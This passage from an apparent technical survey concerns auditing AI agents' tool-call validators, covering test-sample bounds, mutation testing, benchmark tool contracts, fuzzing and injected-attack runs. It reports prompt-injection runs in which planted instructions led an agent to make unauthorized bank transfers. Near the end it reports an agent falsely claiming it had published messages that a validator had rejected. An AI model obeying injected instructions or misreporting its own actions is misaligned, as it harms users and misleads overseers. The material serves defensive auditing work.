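CXI's adapter handled 28 repository changes correctly, and for *n* = 28 the bound is about 10%. Even if these changes had been a random sample, an error rate of nearly one in ten would still be plausible. For larger samples, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

The formula doesn't apply to CXI's cases, because the author chose them. A programmer who thinks of a fault will usually write both a rule and a test for it, so the tests favour faults the code already handles. The cases also don't represent any defined population of calls, so the 10% figure could be too high or too low for the calls a real agent makes.

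Repeated tests cause a similar problem. Singh and Srinivasa report no harmful outcomes in one set of 14 runs and none in another of 36. They give upper bounds of 19% and 8% on the rate of harmful outcomes, and say that these bounds describe the tested cases rather than real deployments. The 14 runs covered seven attack scenarios twice each, at the model setting that minimizes randomness. If the second run of each scenario adds no information, the sample size is seven and the 19% bound rises to 35%.

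In those 14 runs, a check for lines from a secrets file prevented every disclosure. In a separate set of 36 runs, it missed two disclosures, both in the same scenario, because the secret appeared in a form the check didn't recognize. The researchers wrote both sets, so neither was a random sample.

For some validators, the auditor can test every possible value. For example, the auditor can hold the ticket and database fixed, try all 10,000 order numbers, and confirm that the validator accepts exactly one. This leaves no sampling error for that ticket, but the validator may still fail on others.

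### Removing a rule on purpose

Mutation testing evaluates a validator's tests. The auditor makes a small change to the validator, such as deleting one comparison, and runs the tests on this altered version, called a mutant. If every test still passes, the tests don't detect that change.

The specification for `order_id` listed only two negative tests, a nonexistent order and another customer's order. If a programmer deletes the check that compares the order with the ticket, the validator still rejects both orders, so both tests pass. Because this mutant survives, the tests need a third case, such as the order for the lamp on a ticket about the grinder.

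Some mutants survive because the change has no effect. If a pattern already permits exactly four digits, deleting a separate four-character limit may not change what the validator accepts. A person has to examine the surviving mutants to determine which are harmless and which reveal missing tests.

### Checking tools against executable contracts

An effect-bounding validator also depends on the tool doing what its documentation describes. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested this for simulated tools in four agent benchmarks. A person or a model session turned each tool's documentation into a contract, a file of rules that software can check. The rules cover what must be true before a call, what the call should change and what it should leave alone. Where possible, each rule cites its source line in the documentation.

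The checker starts a fresh copy of the environment and records its state. It then calls the tool, records the state again and compares the change with the contract. For example, tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, has a tool that adds mobile data to a phone line. The tool's documentation requires the line to be active. When the checker called the tool on a suspended line and requested 40 gigabytes, the tool added the data and an $80 charge. The code contained the required check only as a comment, so it never ran.

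Bellibatlu and colleagues confirmed seven defects among 34 tools and a problem with how one benchmark graded its tasks. They found most of these by reading the code, and used the checker mainly to confirm and trace them. In the full audit of AgentDojo, which many of the defences described earlier used for testing, they found that at least five of its 25 state-changing tools don't behave as documented. One cancels a calendar event but leaves it in the listings, although the documentation says it will disappear. The researchers don't claim that any defect changed a particular published score.

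The grading problem was in MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital's electronic records. Its tool reports that each write succeeded, but the benchmark never writes to the records. The MedAgentBench paper describes this simplification, which the text the agent reads leaves out. The grader accepts the tool's message as evidence of the write. An audit of the refund agent would make the same mistake if it relied on a "refund rejected" message without checking whether the payment service had moved any money.

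#### What the checker missed

To measure the checker, Bellibatlu and colleagues inserted 51 artificial faults into the benchmarks' tools.

| Inserted fault | Number | Detected | Missed | Not scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports success without making the change | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Ignores a precondition | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Ignores an argument | 21 | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Makes only part of the change | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
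| Breaks a rule that should always hold | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

In 29 of the 33 misses, the contract had a rule for the affected behaviour, but none of the test calls revealed a difference. Some of those faults may have had no effect. Only two misses occurred because the contract lacked a rule.

In a broader test in a small artificial environment, a program automatically altered the code without regard to the kinds of defect the researchers had defined. The checker also missed 225 of the 229 alterations that changed a tool's behaviour. No rule covered the change in 119 of these cases, the test calls never reached a state where the difference appeared in 86, and the checker crashed in 20.

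The checker's fault reports were more reliable. All 25 of its flags in the inserted-fault tests were correct, but it also flagged two of five harmless cases that the researchers had built to resemble defects.

The missed preconditions matter most for validators, because a validator is a precondition on a call. A shop can have the right refund rule, and even a test named after it, but no test that depends on the rule. Deleting the rule and rerunning the tests shows whether any of them fail without it.

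### Required checks that nobody ran

A host can run several validators correctly but omit another that the policy requires. *H-CRSPV* (Miao, Dai and Li, 2026) studies a similar problem in releasing language models. A release might combine a base model with adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. The registered plan requires evidence for each part of the process, but an untrusted party assembles that evidence. A verifier that checks only what that party submits can't detect a missing item.

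H-CRSPV derives the required items from the registered plan before it reads the submission. A host could apply the same rule to tool calls. Let *R* be the list of checks the policy requires and *M* the list the host performed. The gate accepts the call only if every check in *M* passes and *M* = *R*. The comparison has to count repeated items. If a batch refunds two orders, *R* contains two ownership checks, one for each order, so checking one order twice doesn't cover the other.

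Miao and colleagues tested 36 releases with missing evidence. A verifier that examined only the submitted items accepted all 36, while H-CRSPV rejected them all and accepted all six honest releases. Three simpler systems that also checked for completeness gave the same results. The benefit in this test therefore came from comparing the evidence with a complete list, which an ordinary host could do without the rest of H-CRSPV.

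The researchers also tested the step that ties a source program to its registered specification. The prototype accepted six programs and rejected all 60 altered versions. This result covers only the alterations they tried, but auditors can use the same method on validator policies. They can remove a required check from the policy file or change a release's destination, then see whether the gate or its tests detect the change. If neither does, the gate will enforce the wrong policy even when every validator works as written.

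### Fuzzing with outcome checks

Fuzzing runs a program on many automatically generated inputs. Traditional fuzzers look for crashes, but a file tool can read a file outside its permitted folder and return normally. Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), in *ToFu*, describe a fuzzer that looks for such violations in the tools themselves, which sit behind the host's validators. It works as follows:

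1. Software reads the tool's description and the schema of its arguments.
2. A language model helps match each argument to relevant checks from a collection of 74. A path needs different checks from a web address, even though both have the type "string".
3. The fuzzer generates hostile values that still satisfy the schema.
4. If ToFu can observe the tool's internal operation, it records file, process and network activity and compares this activity with the selected checks.
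5. For other tools, it reports a violation if the tool accepts a value that the checks have flagged as unsafe.

The model helps choose the checks and the initial inputs, but it doesn't judge the results. Ananto and colleagues applied ToFu to 3,405 tools on 273 open-source MCP servers and verified faults in 343 tools on 118 servers. They report 253 verified bugs, fewer than the number of affected tools, perhaps because some tools share faulty code.

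About 10% of the tools therefore had a confirmed fault. The rest may have faults that the 74 checks don't cover, because ToFu infers the rules mainly from each tool's description. It can't infer from a description such as "refunds an order" that the order must match the ticket or that earlier refunds count toward the limit.

The shop can add those rules as its own outcome checks. In a test database, a fuzzer creates orders with random payments and earlier refunds, then tries random order numbers and amounts. After each call, code checks that total refunds don't exceed the payment and that no other order has changed. It should also check that every refund the policy permits goes through.

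### Attacks that never reached the agent

An audit with a live agent also has to record whether each attack reached the agent. Singh and Srinivasa adapted three banking tasks from AgentDojo and ran each twice with malicious instructions planted in the data. In four of the six runs, the agent received the instructions and made an unauthorized transfer. In the other two, it never saw the instructions because it made no tool calls.

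In Singh and Srinivasa's test, only four of the six planned attacks reached the agent, and all four succeeded. They keep six as the main denominator and report separately how many attacks reached the agent. Without that second figure, readers could wrongly conclude that the agent resisted a third of the attacks. Keeping all six runs is better than dropping two, because excluding runs after seeing the results can make a defence look better or worse. An auditor testing a validator should also record whether the agent proposed the unauthorized call, because the validator prevented nothing in runs where it didn't.

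The benchmark's own attack checker also had a programming error. It was supposed to look for a private account number in the transfer's subject line, but it counted any transfer to the attacker. Its total of four matched the number of unauthorized transfers that the researchers reconstructed, but did not establish that the attacker had obtained the account number.

Missing results can also change a reported rate. In another experiment, Singh and Srinivasa tested a guard that examined the agent's proposed calls. Of 12 planned attack runs, four caused harm, four didn't, and four had no valid score because the guard's language-model judge failed. Harm therefore occurred in half of the scored runs, but the total for all 12 planned runs could have been anywhere from four to eight.

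Counting the tasks that a fault might affect raises the same issue. In tau2-bench's telecom section, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that 1,135 of 2,285 tasks are graded using data that the faulty refuelling tool can change. None of the benchmark's reference solutions refuels an inactive line, so none triggers the fault. To show that the fault could affect a score, the researchers added steps to 1,120 of the solutions to refuel a suspended line. The grader gave every run full marks with the faulty tool and failed every run after the researchers repaired it.

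### Legitimate calls in the audit

A validator's false-block rate is the share of legitimate calls it blocks, so measuring it requires separate tests on legitimate calls. Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on 100 legitimate workflows with 270 steps in total.

| Type of workflow | Workflows | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50 | 150 |
| Web search and retrieval | 20 | 60 |
| Office work | 12 | 24 |
| Operations | 10 | 20 |
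| Memory | 8 | 16 |

The gate allowed every step and rejected matching attempts to put raw writable text into the same fields, so it didn't avoid false blocks by accepting everything. But Santos-Grueiro specified both the workflows and the policies, and the workflows test whether the gate allows each step rather than whether an agent completes the task. The result shows that the policies permit the work their author had in mind, but it gives less information about unanticipated requests.

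A shop can measure a new validator's false blocks on real requests by logging its verdicts while the existing process still decides each refund. Staff then review a random sample of the calls and mark which ones were legitimate. The upper-bound formula applies if later requests resemble those in the sample. To show with 95% confidence that the false-block rate is below 1%, the shop needs at least 299 legitimate calls in the sample, and the validator must have accepted all of them. If it rejected any, the shop needs a larger sample or a better validator.

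The reason for each rejection matters as well as the number of rejections. Singh and Srinivasa tested a strict validator that permitted only a few exact messages to one service. It rejected both malicious uploads and both legitimate ones. The legitimate messages contained the right information, but the agent had followed the notation in its instructions and written a backslash and the letter "n" where the validator required a line break. When the researchers converted both forms to one standard form before checking, the validator accepted both legitimate uploads and still rejected both attacks. Each result comes from only two runs, but the cause is clear because the researchers could examine the rejected text.

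After each of the strict validator's four rejections, the agent claimed to have published the message, and it didn't try again. An audit that relied on the agent's reports would have missed both false blocks. The auditor should therefore compare the validator's log with the receiving service's records, and check that the host tells the user when it rejects a call.
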